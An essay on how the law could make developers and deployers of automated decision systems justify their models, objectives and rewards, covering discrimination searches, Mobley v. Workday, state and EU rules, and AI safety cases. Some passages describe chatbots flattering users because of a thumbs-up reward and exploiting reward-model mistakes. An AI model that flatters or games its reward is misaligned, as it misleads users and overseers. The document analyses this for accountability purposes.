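Suppose a lender scores 100 men and 100 women, and 60 people in each group would repay a loan. One model wrongly approves 15 men and wrongly rejects 5, and it wrongly approves 5 women and wrongly rejects 15, so it approves 70 men and 50 women. A second model wrongly approves 10 people and wrongly rejects 10 in each group, so it approves 60 men and 60 women. Both models make 40 mistakes in 200 decisions, including 20 bad loans, but only the first approves more men than women.

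Many models can predict about equally well and still differ in whom they get wrong, because training involves many arbitrary choices, such as which inputs to include and in what order to show the examples. Computer scientists call this *model multiplicity*. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that when a model has a disparate impact, a less discriminatory one that performs equally well almost always exists. They count two models as equal if their performance differs by less than a threshold suited to the context, so the strength of their conclusion depends on that threshold. A generous threshold makes alternatives easy to find.

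A very accurate model may also be unable to close a gap in approval rates without losing accuracy. If 50% of one group and 40% of an equally large group would repay, a perfectly accurate lender has a ten-point gap. To close it, the lender must misjudge at least 5% of all applicants, which is equivalent to 10% of one group. So for any model less than 95% accurate, some set of decisions would be at least as accurate and have no gap.

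Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, prove a general version of this. Their proof assumes the lender knows who will repay when making decisions. It therefore answers a lender's claim that the gap is mathematically unavoidable, but it doesn't show that a real model could remove the gap.

### What "equally effective" means

If a lender plots its candidate models by accuracy and by gap, some will do worse than another candidate on both. The remaining models form the *Pareto frontier*, along which the lender can reduce the gap only by giving up accuracy. In this invented example, the lender has tested every model on the same 2,000 past applicants, and its previous model was 79.5% accurate:

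| Model | Accuracy | Approval gap (points) | Equally accurate? | Within 1 point? | Within the margin of error? | Better than the previous model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 82.0% | 12.0 | | | | |
| A | 81.7% | 11.5 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | 80.6% | 7.0 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| C | 79.8% | 4.0 | No | No | No | Yes |
| D | 81.2% | 12.5 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Model D is off the frontier, and a critic cannot use it because its gap is larger than the current model's. The outcome for the other three depends on the standard. If the alternative must be exactly as accurate, as the Justice Department's 2026 opinion comes close to requiring, the lender wins against all three. If it only has to beat the previous model, the critic can win with C and cut the gap by two-thirds.

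*Algorithmic UDAP* (Gillis, Stacy and colleagues, 2025) reports that regulators have used phrases ranging from "equally effective" to "serve the same purpose". Lenders rarely follow a rigid rule, but the last three standards in the table all occur in practice, with a tolerance of one or two points.

A fixed tolerance can accept an alternative that hardly helps, like A, and reject one that helps a lot, like B. Gillis and colleagues found both problems when they trained hundreds of models on public datasets. On census data, one model qualified within a one-point tolerance although it reduced the disparity by only 0.75%. On German credit data, some models nearly eliminated the disparity but lost about 4.5% in accuracy, more than twice the largest tolerance tested. Gillis and colleagues compare a fixed tolerance with a rule based on consumer protection law, which weighs the harm against the benefit.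 If the rule requires the gap to shrink by at least two points for each point of accuracy lost, B and C qualify and A doesn't.

Whether B falls within the margin of error depends on how one calculates the margin. With 2,000 applicants, the current model's accuracy is uncertain by about 1.7 points either way, and B falls inside that range. But both models scored the same people, so one can also compare them case by case. Suppose only the current model was right about 94 applicants and only B was right about 66. That difference is statistically significant ($z\approx2.2$), so B is reliably less accurate. The lender and the critic could each cite a correct calculation from the same data. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) develops a formal test of whether an alternative exists given limited data, and requires the alternative to be at least as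 accurate for each group separately.

One dispute over such an alternative ended unresolved. The law firm Relman Colfax monitored the online lender Upstart from 2020 to 2024 on behalf of two advocacy groups. It found lower approval rates for Black applicants and identified what it considered a viable model with a smaller disparity. Upstart rejected that model as too inaccurate and offered its own, whose benefits the monitor did not validate, according to Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report*. American Banker's *In AI-based lending, is there an accuracy vs. fairness tradeoff?* reports that the monitor objected to requiring an alternative to perform exactly as well as the original when nobody knows exactly how any model will perform.

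The monitor was right that exact equality is a bad standard, but how much accuracy a lender should give up depends on what the accuracy is for, not on statistical uncertainty. Model B would make 28 more mistakes in 2,000 decisions and reduce the gap by five points, and a court could sensibly weigh one against the other. It would help if the court set the tolerable loss before either side knew which candidate models would qualify.

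### Making the defendant search

Black, Koepke and colleagues propose that a company whose model has a disparate impact should have to show, as part of its justification, that it made a reasonable search for less discriminatory models before deploying its own. They would also write this duty into new regulations. Developers already train and compare many candidate models to find the most accurate, so comparing their disparate impacts as well adds fairly little work. The EEOC's 1978 guidelines set a precedent by treating a search for alternatives as part of a validation study.

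Fagan (2025) disagrees in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*. He finds it hard to see why a defendant would carry out a costly search honestly, since a successful search produces evidence against its own model. He would leave the burden with plaintiffs, provided they can get data for testing.

Lending offers some evidence, because American banks have run such programmes for decades. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors. Every interviewee at a regulated lender described a dedicated fair lending unit, but lenders varied widely in how they searched for alternatives. They did the work mainly because government examiners regularly inspected it. The researchers recruited partly through their own contacts, so their sample may be more conscientious than the industry. The findings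 support Fagan's doubt about incentives, but they also suggest inspection as a remedy, since defendants do search when somebody checks. The consumer finance regulator has since removed disparate impact from its main credit discrimination rule, which weakens the pressure on lenders to search.

### When may the search stop?

The most common objection is that a search could go on forever. Laufer and colleagues prove that finding the *least* discriminatory model is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case. But they also show that, with full information about the population, a company can efficiently get very close to the best. If an alternative has to be better by a meaningful amount, a challenger is unlikely to find one once the company has got that close.

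Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, offer a stopping rule. A company keeps retraining its model with different random choices, discards any version that isn't accurate enough, and keeps the one with the smallest gap. Let $U_t$ be that model's true gap after $t$ attempts, $c$ the cost of training one more model, and $b$ the value of reducing the gap by one point. The company may stop when

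$$E[U_t-U_{t+1}]\le\frac{c}{b}$$

The company can't observe the left side, so the method calculates an upper limit on it that holds with, say, 95% probability. The company can then use that limit to show a court that further retraining was unlikely to help much.

In tests on public credit, employment and mortgage data, the gap often varied by about 20 points between models, while accuracy usually varied by less than five. After about 60 models, each new one narrowed the gap by only hundredths of a point. The experiments used about four million models and cost roughly \$165 in computing time. But each model was trained on at most 3,000 records. A lender may have millions, and models trained on more data would probably differ less.

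The rule also shows why chatbots are a harder case. Suppose society values a one-point reduction in some harm at \$50,000. If a training run costs \$100, the search should continue until the next run is expected to reduce the harm by less than 0.002 points. If a run costs \$1 million, the threshold is 20 points. The search is therefore hard to justify for a large model unless $b$ counts the harm to all its users, and the developer shouldn't set that figure.

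### Gains that vanish on new data

A model may look less harmful on the test data only by chance. Suppose the true gaps of 100 candidate models have a standard deviation of one point, and the test measures each gap with a standard error of two points. The candidate with the smallest measured gap will look about 5.6 points better than average, but on new applicants it will be only about 1.1 points better.

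Laufer and colleagues tried this search on census data. They retrained a model up to 100 times, picked the version with the smallest gap on one set of people, and checked it on another. On average, the gap on the second set kept shrinking as they tried more versions, with no loss of performance, so at least some of the gain was real.

A critic can exploit luck more easily than a developer can, because once a system is in use, the critic can see who applied and pick a model that happens to treat those people evenly. For example, a rule could memorise the right answer for every past case and approve all the recent applicants. That rule would be worthless, despite having perfect accuracy on the old data and no gap between groups on the new data. Laufer and colleagues therefore want courts to ask whether an alternative can *reasonably be expected* to do better on future cases, and to be more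 suspicious of complicated models. They add that the data available before deployment are the fairest basis for judging what the developer did, while later data are more useful for deciding what it should do next.

### The risk of using group data

A company can't compare gaps between groups without knowing or estimating which group people belong to, and choosing a model because of its results by race may lead to a lawsuit. King and Wang think the law against reverse discrimination has made well-meaning employers reluctant to adopt less harmful alternatives on their own.

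They would let the algorithm take account of group results while it learns from past data, but not when it selects people. That is legally safer than adjusting individual scores, which the 1991 Act forbids. It also differs from what New Haven did in *Ricci*, because the employer isn't withholding a promotion that someone has already earned by taking a test. But it still carries legal risk, particularly while the Justice Department regards balancing as the main evil of disparate impact law.

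### Estimating the frontier from small models

A worker who can't train an alternative to a large hiring model might still be able to prove that a better model exists. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do this with small models. The worker needs some test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the contested model's size and how much data it was trained on.

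The worker trains several small models to minimise prediction error plus a penalty on the gap between groups. A heavier penalty gives a smaller gap and usually more error, so varying it traces out a frontier for small models. To predict the frontier for the large model, Cen and colleagues derive a formula for the lowest error $L$ at each gap $\Delta$:

$$L(\Delta)=C_1+\frac{C_2}{N^{C_3}}+\frac{C_2}{D^{C_4}}+s(\Delta)$$

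$N$ is the number of adjustable values in the model and $D$ is the number of training examples. The curve $s(\Delta)$, which has three constants of its own, doesn't depend on $N$ or $D$. A bigger model or more data therefore moves the whole frontier down without changing its shape. The worker fits the seven constants to the small models, puts in the large model's $N$ and $D$, and measures how far the contested model lies from the predicted frontier.

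Estimating seven constants requires at least seven models, hence the headline figure of "as few as 7". The experiments used far more, with three runs at each of 100 penalty settings. All of the data, on 10,000 people, were synthetic, and the researchers varied model size but not the amount of data. One set of constants matched the frontiers for several model sizes well, though imperfectly.

They also found that many different sets of constants fit about equally well. This is a serious weakness, because curves that are close for small models can diverge for a large one. Cen and colleagues call the method conservative because real training rarely finds the best models. But they also suggest choosing a curve that lies below every observed point, which would tend to make the contested model look worse.

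A plaintiff with a reliable estimate might still lose. Title VII requires showing that the employer refused to adopt an alternative, which is hard to show if nobody has built the alternative model. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that courts may not accept the estimate as proof, but suggest that a plaintiff could use it to persuade a judge to order access to the model or its data. That seems to be its best use at present.

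### Alternatives to the objective itself

All of these searches keep the same objective and look for a better model. Laufer and colleagues deliberately set aside challenges to the target. When the objective is in dispute, the old measure of success is no longer a valid test of whether an alternative is as good as the original system.

Suppose an insurer's hiring model predicts supervisor ratings, and a critic proposes a model that predicts payment errors instead. The current model's scores have a correlation of 0.35 with ratings, compared with 0.22 for the alternative. But when independent reviewers judge the quality of completed claims, the alternative's scores correlate more strongly with their judgments, at 0.27 compared with 0.20. The alternative is therefore better at finding good claims handlers, even though it is worse at predicting ratings. The comparison has to use a measure that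 neither model was trained to predict, because each model will tend to do better on the measure it was trained on.

For a system trained on a reward, a critic could propose at least three other changes:

| Alternative | How to test it | Main cost | Who could test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another target variable | Train a second prediction model and compare both with an independent measure | Collecting the new outcome | The developer or deployer, or an outsider who has the data |
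| A smaller or zero weight on one reward term | Train the system again, several times at each weight | Computing | The developer |
| Different raters | Collect new comparisons, train a new reward model, then train the system again | Raters' time and computing | The developer (an outsider could do all but the last part) |
| A limit on optimisation | Grade answers from copies of the system saved earlier in training | Graders' time | The developer, or an outsider with access to the copies |

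Changing a target variable costs little in computing, as the \$165 bill suggests, but the new outcome may take years to observe. A lender that wants to predict repayment over ten years can't test that target right away.

Reweighting a reward is the reverse, because the developer can measure the results at once but has to pay for the training. In the earlier example of a chatbot rewarded for thumbs-up clicks, a weight of 0.2 gave 82% helpful answers and 6% flattering ones. Suppose a weight of 0.1 gives 81.5% and 3%. Halving the flattery seems worth losing half a point of helpfulness, but the lower weight fails a standard that requires exactly equal helpfulness. Even measuring the loss to within half a point would be expensive, because graders would need about 45,000 answers from each version if the two versions answered different questions.

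Changing the raters may change more than the critic intended. If patients replace doctors as judges of medical answers, the chatbot may drop its jargon but also become less accurate, so the developer has to check both. An outsider can collect patients' choices, train a small reward model on them and show that it ranks the chatbot's existing answers differently. That doesn't show how a chatbot trained on that reward model would behave, because the chatbot would also learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

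Limiting optimisation is usually the easiest alternative to test, since the developer may already have earlier copies of the model. It may also do no harm to quality, because overoptimisation can make later versions worse. A developer who expects to have to justify a reward should therefore keep those copies.

### Why an outsider usually can't carry the burden

Cen and colleagues imagine a plaintiff who challenges a tool that screens written applications and video interviews. The plaintiff can't afford to train a comparable model and asks for the training data, which the developer withholds as a trade secret. A request to use the model as a starting point fails for the same reason. If the employer bought the tool, the developer may not be a party to the case. The remaining mathematical methods work for short lists of facts about people but not for video.

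A critic of a chatbot's reward is in a worse position. The formula from Cen and colleagues covers yes-or-no decisions about two groups, so it can't predict how often a chatbot would flatter people under another reward. Fagan's condition, access to testing data, would often be enough to challenge a hiring target, but it would let a critic of a reward only measure the harm, not test a remedy. The critic could test another reward on a small, openly available model, but the developer would reply, reasonably, that its larger model might respond differently.

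Dividing the work between the critic and the developer would make more sense. The critic would name an alternative and give a reason to expect less harm from it, such as a result from a small model. The developer would then have to test it within a budget set by the court or regulator, or show that an earlier search had already covered it. Both could start with the saved copies and pay for new training only if those didn't settle the matter. The developer could still run the test badly, for example by tuning its own reward for much longer than the critic's. The critic would therefore need to see the training records as well as the result.

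## Who can be made to justify an objective

A court can order a developer to test another objective only if the law makes the developer responsible for the harm. This problem did not arise in *Griggs* because Duke Power, although it bought its tests from publishers, decided to use them, set the pass marks and kept the personnel files of the people who took them. When an employer subscribes to an AI screening tool, the employer is the deployer. It rejects the applicants and is legally responsible for the result, but the vendor that developed the tool chose what the tool predicts and holds the training records.

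### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through the software company Workday's recruiting platform and got none of them. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers.

Title VII and the federal laws on age and disability discrimination define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Judge Rita Lin held in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) that this definition can cover a software vendor if employers have handed it part of the hiring decision. She contrasted the defendant, Workday, with a spreadsheet company, which takes no part in choosing whom to hire even if an employer uses its software to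 sort applicants by birth date and drop everyone over 40. Workday's tools allegedly recommended some applicants and rejected others.

Lin also asked Workday about a vendor that secretly screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer accepted that the employer could be sued for intentional discrimination only if it knew about the screening, so if it didn't know, nobody would be liable without agent liability. The example is weaker for disparate impact, because an employer is liable for that even if it knew nothing. But an applicant who could sue only the employer might still face a defendant who can't explain the tool.

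Workday could argue that it isn't an employer's agent, because an agent is someone the employer controls and employers can't control decision rules they aren't allowed to see. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, replies that under the common law a right of control is enough, even if the employer seldom uses it. Employers can cancel the contract, switch features off, audit the results and overrule individual rejections. This answers the legal question well, but none of these powers lets an employer change what the tool predicts. Chang adds that the agent theory survives the federal retreat from disparate impact because it rests on the wording of the statute, not on government guidance.

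Workday has lost most of the later rulings on whether the claims can proceed. In June 2026 Lin allowed claims under California's employment law, which makes a vendor liable for its own part in the hiring, not only for what its customers did, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. Workday also argued that the federal age law protects employees but not job applicants from disparate impact. HR Dive notes that two appeals courts have held this, but Lin disagreed, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal the point immediately. That is the latest ruling listed in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Law360's running list of reports on the case.

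More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, which Lin provisionally allowed to proceed as a group action in May 2025. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked her to break up the group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people in the group. It also argues that two different companies built the three disputed features, and that each customer switches them on and configures them for itself. Finally, it says the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and the nearly 500 that had not.

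The last argument is weaker than it sounds, because most applicants to most employers are rejected or hear nothing. Testing it would require comparing how often older applicants failed at the two kinds of employer, but the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data they obtained doesn't record it. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

So far the case has established only that applicants may sue a vendor that allegedly does part of the hiring. Nobody has proved that Workday's tools have a disparate impact or that Workday acted as an agent, and other courts are free to disagree with Lin. Workday has also not yet had to justify what its tools look for. If it has to, the usual defence under Title VII will be awkward, because that defence concerns the "position in question" and more than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software. Workday would need evidence about many jobs that it knows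 little about.

### Evidence that neither company has to produce

A May 2026 ruling showed how plaintiffs can fail to get evidence from either the vendor or the employer. A magistrate judge refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data, because Workday has no legal right to obtain the data on demand. Yet some customers had told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday, according to Maatman and colleagues in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. The judge encouraged the parties to resolve the problem themselves.

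The plaintiffs also asked for the results of Workday's bias tests and lost again. Workday's lawyers had selected the data for those tests to give legal advice, so attorney-client privilege protected the results. Workday had said in a public fact sheet that it tests for bias, but the judge held that this did not waive the privilege. A vendor can therefore advertise its testing while keeping the results secret. If it had the burden of persuasion, however, it normally couldn't rely on those results without disclosing them.

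### What current rules ask for

Several governments have written rules for automated decisions since 2021, but few of the rules require anybody to defend an objective:

| Rule | Start | Who has the duty | What they must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's employment regulations | October 2025 | Employers and their agents | A justification once someone shows a disparate impact, plus four years of records |
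| New Jersey's disparate impact rules | December 2025 | Employers, landlords, lenders and others | A justification once someone shows a disparate impact |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Enforced since July 2023 | Employers and employment agencies | Yearly statistics and a notice to candidates |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | January 2027 | Developers and deployers | Notices, explanations and three years of records |
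| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | December 2027 or August 2028 | Mostly developers | Technical records, including reasons for design choices |

California and New Jersey keep the structure of *Griggs* and apply it to automated tools. California also counts a company that screens applicants for an employer as the employer's agent, and it treats anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, as relevant evidence. Employers there must keep records that include data used to customise a system for them. New Jersey's rules extend to housing and lending. Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* contrasts recent action on disparate impact by New Jersey and New York with the federal order to stop pursuing it.

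Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that since October 2026, Connecticut employers have not been able to defend themselves by pointing out that an automated tool made the decision. The state's civil rights commission may consider anti-bias testing, but testing does not guarantee a defence.

New York City requires much less. An employer that uses an automated hiring tool must have an independent auditor calculate how each sex and racial group fares, and must publish a summary. The law sets no minimum ratio for the tool to meet and doesn't require evidence that the tool predicts good work. It also leaves out age, so an audit would not test the main claim against Workday.

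Compliance appears to have been poor. For their 2024 study *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues had student investigators check the websites of 391 employers, where they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers had broken the law, because it covers only tools that strongly influence the decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. Mills reports that in December 2025 state auditors called the city's enforcement "ineffective" and blamed misrouted complaints and superficial reviews of the published audits. Fines of up to \$1,500 per violation, with each day counted separately, matter only if someone checks for violations.

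Colorado has moved away from requiring justification. Its 2024 AI Act would have required impact assessments and reasonable care to prevent discrimination, but in May 2026, before it took effect, the state replaced it with a law based on disclosure (Morrison Foerster, 2026). Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a developer must tell deployers the system's intended uses, its known limits and the categories of its training data. A deployer must tell people that it uses the system. If a decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain what part the system played.

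A rejected applicant in Colorado will be able to learn the tool's name, its version and the kinds of personal data it used, but the law doesn't expressly entitle the applicant to learn what the tool predicts. An employer that builds a tool purely for its own use doesn't count as a developer, so it doesn't have to write the documentation. The law also doesn't cover most chatbots, if nobody markets them for decisions about jobs, loans or similar matters and their terms of use forbid using them for such decisions.

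Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce these disclosure duties. Until 2030, the office must first give a company 60 days to fix a violation, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. People can still sue for discrimination under the state's existing law.

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring developers to explain the objective itself. For high-risk systems, which include hiring tools, developers must state in their technical records "what the system is designed to optimise for" and give their reasons for key design choices. The EU has postponed this duty to December 2027 for hiring and similar uses, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Developers of new general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, have had to keep a similar record since August 2025 and show it to the EU's AI Office on request.

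That is nearly the document a critic would want, but the developer writes it for regulators, so a rejected applicant has no general right to read it. Giving a reason for a target is also easier than showing that the target measures the right thing. A developer can say it predicted arrests because arrest records were available, without showing that arrests were the right thing to predict.

### Rules that make secrecy costly

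The law can also let a company keep its secrets but make it bear the consequences. The European Court of Justice did this in 1989 in a case about Danfoss, a Danish engineering firm. Danfoss paid everyone in a grade the same basic wage and added individual supplements for things like flexibility, training and seniority. Among 157 workers, men earned on average 6.85% more than women. The workers couldn't see how Danfoss calculated the supplements, so they couldn't tell which supplement had caused the gap.

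In *Danfoss*, the Court held that if a pay system totally lacks transparency, and a woman shows that women earn less on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that the system is not discriminatory. She doesn't have to identify the pay supplement responsible. Title VII gives similar relief when an employer's practices can't be separated for analysis, while *Danfoss* applies when the employer hasn't disclosed the parts of its pay system.

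The Court was also suspicious of the measures. If "flexibility" meant the quality of someone's work, and women were systematically paid less for it, then Danfoss must have been misapplying the measure, because the Court found it inconceivable that women's work was generally worse. An employer that trains a hiring model on supervisor ratings could face the same argument about the ratings.

A later case applied a milder version to hiring. A German company had twice rejected Galina Meister, an engineer, and she wanted to know whom it had hired instead. The Court held in 2012 that she had no right to the information, but that a national court could count the company's refusal to disclose anything as one of the facts suggesting discrimination.

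These cases cover only discrimination. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers other harms and treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, though a substantially modified product can count as new.

Suppose a chatbot persuades someone to stop taking a medicine, and they fall seriously ill. If the person presents enough facts to make their claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. If the developer refuses, the court must presume that the chatbot was defective. A separate presumption covers cases that remain excessively difficult to prove even after disclosure, for instance because the technology is complex, but the claimant must still show that a defect is likely. The developer can rebut either presumption.

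The directive provides compensation only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data, so discrimination or bad career advice isn't enough by itself. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a poorly chosen reward may or may not make it defective. Information as such is not a product, and developers will probably argue that a bad answer is only information. Free software developed outside commercial activity is exempt.

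*Danfoss* is the better model for auditing objectives, with one change. Danfoss could have explained its pay supplements, but no developer can fully explain a large neural network. If the burden shifted whenever a system was hard to understand, it would shift for every chatbot, and a developer that opened its files would be no better off than one that hid them. The burden should instead shift when a developer withholds records or has failed to keep records it should have kept.

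### The records an auditor would need

To audit an objective, one needs records from both companies:

| Record | What it would show | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| The target variable, or every reward term with its weight | What training pushed the system towards | Developer |
| Instructions to raters, and who the raters were | What "good" meant to the people who judged the answers | Developer, or a firm it hired |
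| A sample of the training data or comparisons | Errors, gaps and misleading combinations | Developer |
| A dated log of training changes, with saved copies of the system | Which change came before the harm | Developer |
| Settings, pass marks and instructions added by the user company | Whether the harm comes from the use | Deployer |
| Results by group, and how often staff overruled the system | Whether there is a harm, and how much the system decides | Deployer |

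Chatbot developers publish more about how their models should behave than about the rewards used to train them. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models belong to the written layer of an objective. They describe intended behavior at length but don't give the terms of the training reward or their weights. The Model Spec already included a rule against sycophancy when the 2025 update made ChatGPT flatter its users. The public learned from OpenAI's later explanation that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

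The published documents are still useful to a critic because they commit the developer to a purpose in advance. The developer can't later defend a chatbot that flatters users by claiming that it intended this from the start.

Fuller publication is possible. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, included excerpts from the instructions to raters and a demographic survey of the raters. The non-profit Allen Institute for AI has released preference data, training code and reward models for its Tülu 3 models. This shows that the records can be put in publishable form, although a company that sells access to its models would have more to lose by publishing them.

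### The trade-secret objection

Developers object to publishing a reward because it is expensive to get right and easy to copy. The list of terms and weights could save a rival months of experiments. Publication also helps people cheat. If applicants know that a hiring tool gives higher scores to a certain phrase, they will all use it, and the tool will stop working.

Both objections are mainly about publication, which an audit doesn't require. American courts already let opposing experts read source code in patent cases under orders that forbid them to share it. An auditor could read a reward specification on the same terms. Leaks remain possible, and a developer could reasonably refuse an expert who also works for a competitor.

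The objection is also much weaker for some records than for others. Exact weights may well be valuable, but the fact that a hiring tool predicts length of service is hardly worth keeping secret, and a rejected applicant may need only that fact to know what to challenge.

A court can also protect a secret without letting its owner benefit from it. Houston's public schools once scored teachers with a private company's secret formula, and teachers could lose their jobs over scores they couldn't check. In 2017 a federal judge let the teachers' constitutional claim go to trial. He reasoned that if such secrecy denies people a fair process, the remedy is to stop using the scores, not to force the company to reveal the formula. Private companies don't owe people the same constitutional protections as a public employer, but a legislature could give them the same choice between showing the evidence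 and ending the use.

In Colorado, a developer may withhold trade secrets from a deployer but must disclose that it has done so. The deployer must give the applicant a similar notice. Neither notice has any stated effect on who wins a later dispute. A legislature could add that a company that withholds a record can't ask the court to assume the record would have helped it.

### Dividing the duty

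The simplest division is for each company to justify what it controls. The developer would defend its choice of objective for the uses it advertises. The deployer would defend its decision to use the system for a particular job, along with the settings and pass marks it chooses.

Suppose the insurer from the earlier examples buys a hiring tool that predicts whether a new claims handler will stay for two years. Rejected applicants show that it turns away a disproportionate number of people over 50. The vendor would have to explain how it defined staying, which other targets it considered and how accurate the tool is for employees who weren't in its training data. The insurer would have to explain why two years' service matters for its claims handlers, and why it set the cut-off where it did.

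If the vendor refused to reveal whether it counted retirement as a failure to stay, the court could assume that it did. Similarly, the insurer would lose a point that its applicants' records could have settled if it had thrown them away. If the insurer had used the tool to choose managers, against the vendor's instructions, the insurer alone would have to justify that use. If it had retrained the tool on its own target, it would also take over the developer's duty.

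Sometimes it will be unclear who is responsible for a harm. Colorado makes developers and deployers liable for discrimination according to their relative fault, as Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado’s AI Landscape* explains. That divides liability fairly between two companies, but it could be hard on an applicant who has to prove each company's share without seeing either one's records. It would be better to let the applicant recover the whole amount from either company and leave the two to divide it afterwards. Colorado also voids contract terms that shield a company from liability for its own discrimination. Without a rule like that, a large vendor could use its standard contract to shift the whole cost to its customers.

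This would be hard on small employers, who can't check a vendor's claims. They could reasonably rely on the vendor's validation file if it covers the job in question. An employer that bought a tool with no such file should not be able to use its inability to inspect how the tool worked as a defense, since it could have bought a different tool or none.

Many chatbot companies serve the public directly, so one company has both duties. Dividing them matters when another business builds a service on the chatbot and adds its own instructions. Suppose a bank tells its chatbot to be enthusiastic about customers' plans, and the chatbot flatters people in 6% of answers. Either company can run the same questions without the instruction, which costs very little compared with retraining. If the rate stays at 6%, the developer has to justify the reward, but if it falls to 1%, the bank has to justify its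 instruction. If it falls to 3%, both have something to explain, and the developer might fairly be asked why its model took a request for enthusiasm so far.

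## Safety cases and justification before any harm

Under *Griggs*, an employer doesn't have to justify a practice until someone has shown that it does harm. That is tolerable in hiring because a court can award back pay or order the employer to hire a rejected applicant, but a court has no comparable remedy for someone who died after following a chatbot's advice.

Waiting for proof also does more harm when a system serves many people. Suppose 200,000 people a day ask a chatbot about stopping a medicine, and in one of every thousand conversations it encourages someone to stop a drug that is dangerous to stop suddenly. It will give 200 such answers on the first day, and 18,000 in the three months a critic might need to prove the pattern. With the very worst harms, such as a biological attack planned with an AI system's help, even the first proven case would be a disaster.

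Some dangerous industries therefore require the justification first. Before a company can build or run a nuclear plant, a regulator may have to approve the plant's *safety case*, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety cases spread after several industrial accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when engineers began to doubt that following design rules was enough to make a plant safe.

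### The four parts

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) applies safety cases to the most capable general-purpose AI systems. It divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, and sketches each part for an imaginary chatbot.

The *objectives* are the safety requirements the system must meet. In the sketch, the chance that the chatbot causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths must be below one in ten million per year. The *arguments* are claims that together imply that the system meets the objectives. In the sketch, the main argument is that the chatbot couldn't cause such an event even if it tried, which is split into claims that it lacks particular dangerous abilities. The *evidence* for those claims includes test results and reports from outsiders who tried to make the chatbot misbehave. The *scope* is the set of conditions under which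 the case holds, such as who can use the chatbot and which safeguards are running. The sketch allows for some improvement in the chatbot's abilities, beyond which the developer has to write a new case.

In a safety case, the developer must explain why the tests a system has passed are enough, not just list them. Like Kane's validity argument, a safety case fails if any link in its reasoning fails. The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe, so the developer has the burden of persuasion from the beginning.

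A *safety objective* is a limit that the finished system must respect, and a system can meet it even if its training objective is flawed. For example, a chatbot trained on a reward that favours flattery could meet a limit on dangerous advice because a filter blocks the worst answers. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the training objective appears only in the description of the scope, which says that the developer used human feedback to make the chatbot helpful, harmless and honest. A developer could complete that safety case without defending the reward. To audit a training objective this way, a regulator would have to require an argument about it.

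### Risk below a regulator's threshold

Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Affirmative safety*, propose that regulators name the risks and set an acceptable level for each, and that developers show their activities stay below it. Their example limits are 1 in 100,000 for a major security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons and 1 in 10,000 for a widespread, significant increase in discrimination. Their precedent is nuclear power, where a reactor's designer must show that core damage is expected less than once in 10,000 years.

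The nuclear limit is set per unit of time, but the proposed AI limits are probabilities that don't specify a time period or what they cover. If a limit of 1 in 100,000 applies to each system, and ten developers each release five systems a year, the total risk could be as high as about 1 in 2,000 a year. A regulator would have to say whether the limit covers one system, one company or the whole industry.

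It is also hard to see how a developer could demonstrate such small probabilities. Nuclear engineers can combine the known failure rates of pumps and valves, but nobody has a comparable list of components and failure rates for a neural network. Wasil and colleagues suggest technical evidence drawn from what the system does, how it works internally and how the developer trained it, along with evidence about the company itself, such as its security and emergency plans. They acknowledged in 2024 that research on the inner workings of these networks had not yet produced anything that would meaningfully strengthen a safety argument.

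One of their suggested experiments, called "sandwiching", is well suited to auditing rewards. A novice gives the feedback that trains a system, and an expert then checks whether the system learned to do the task or only to satisfy the novice. For example, if patients without medical training rate a chatbot's answers, pharmacists can check whether it has learned to tell patients what they want to hear.

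### A safety case for one reward

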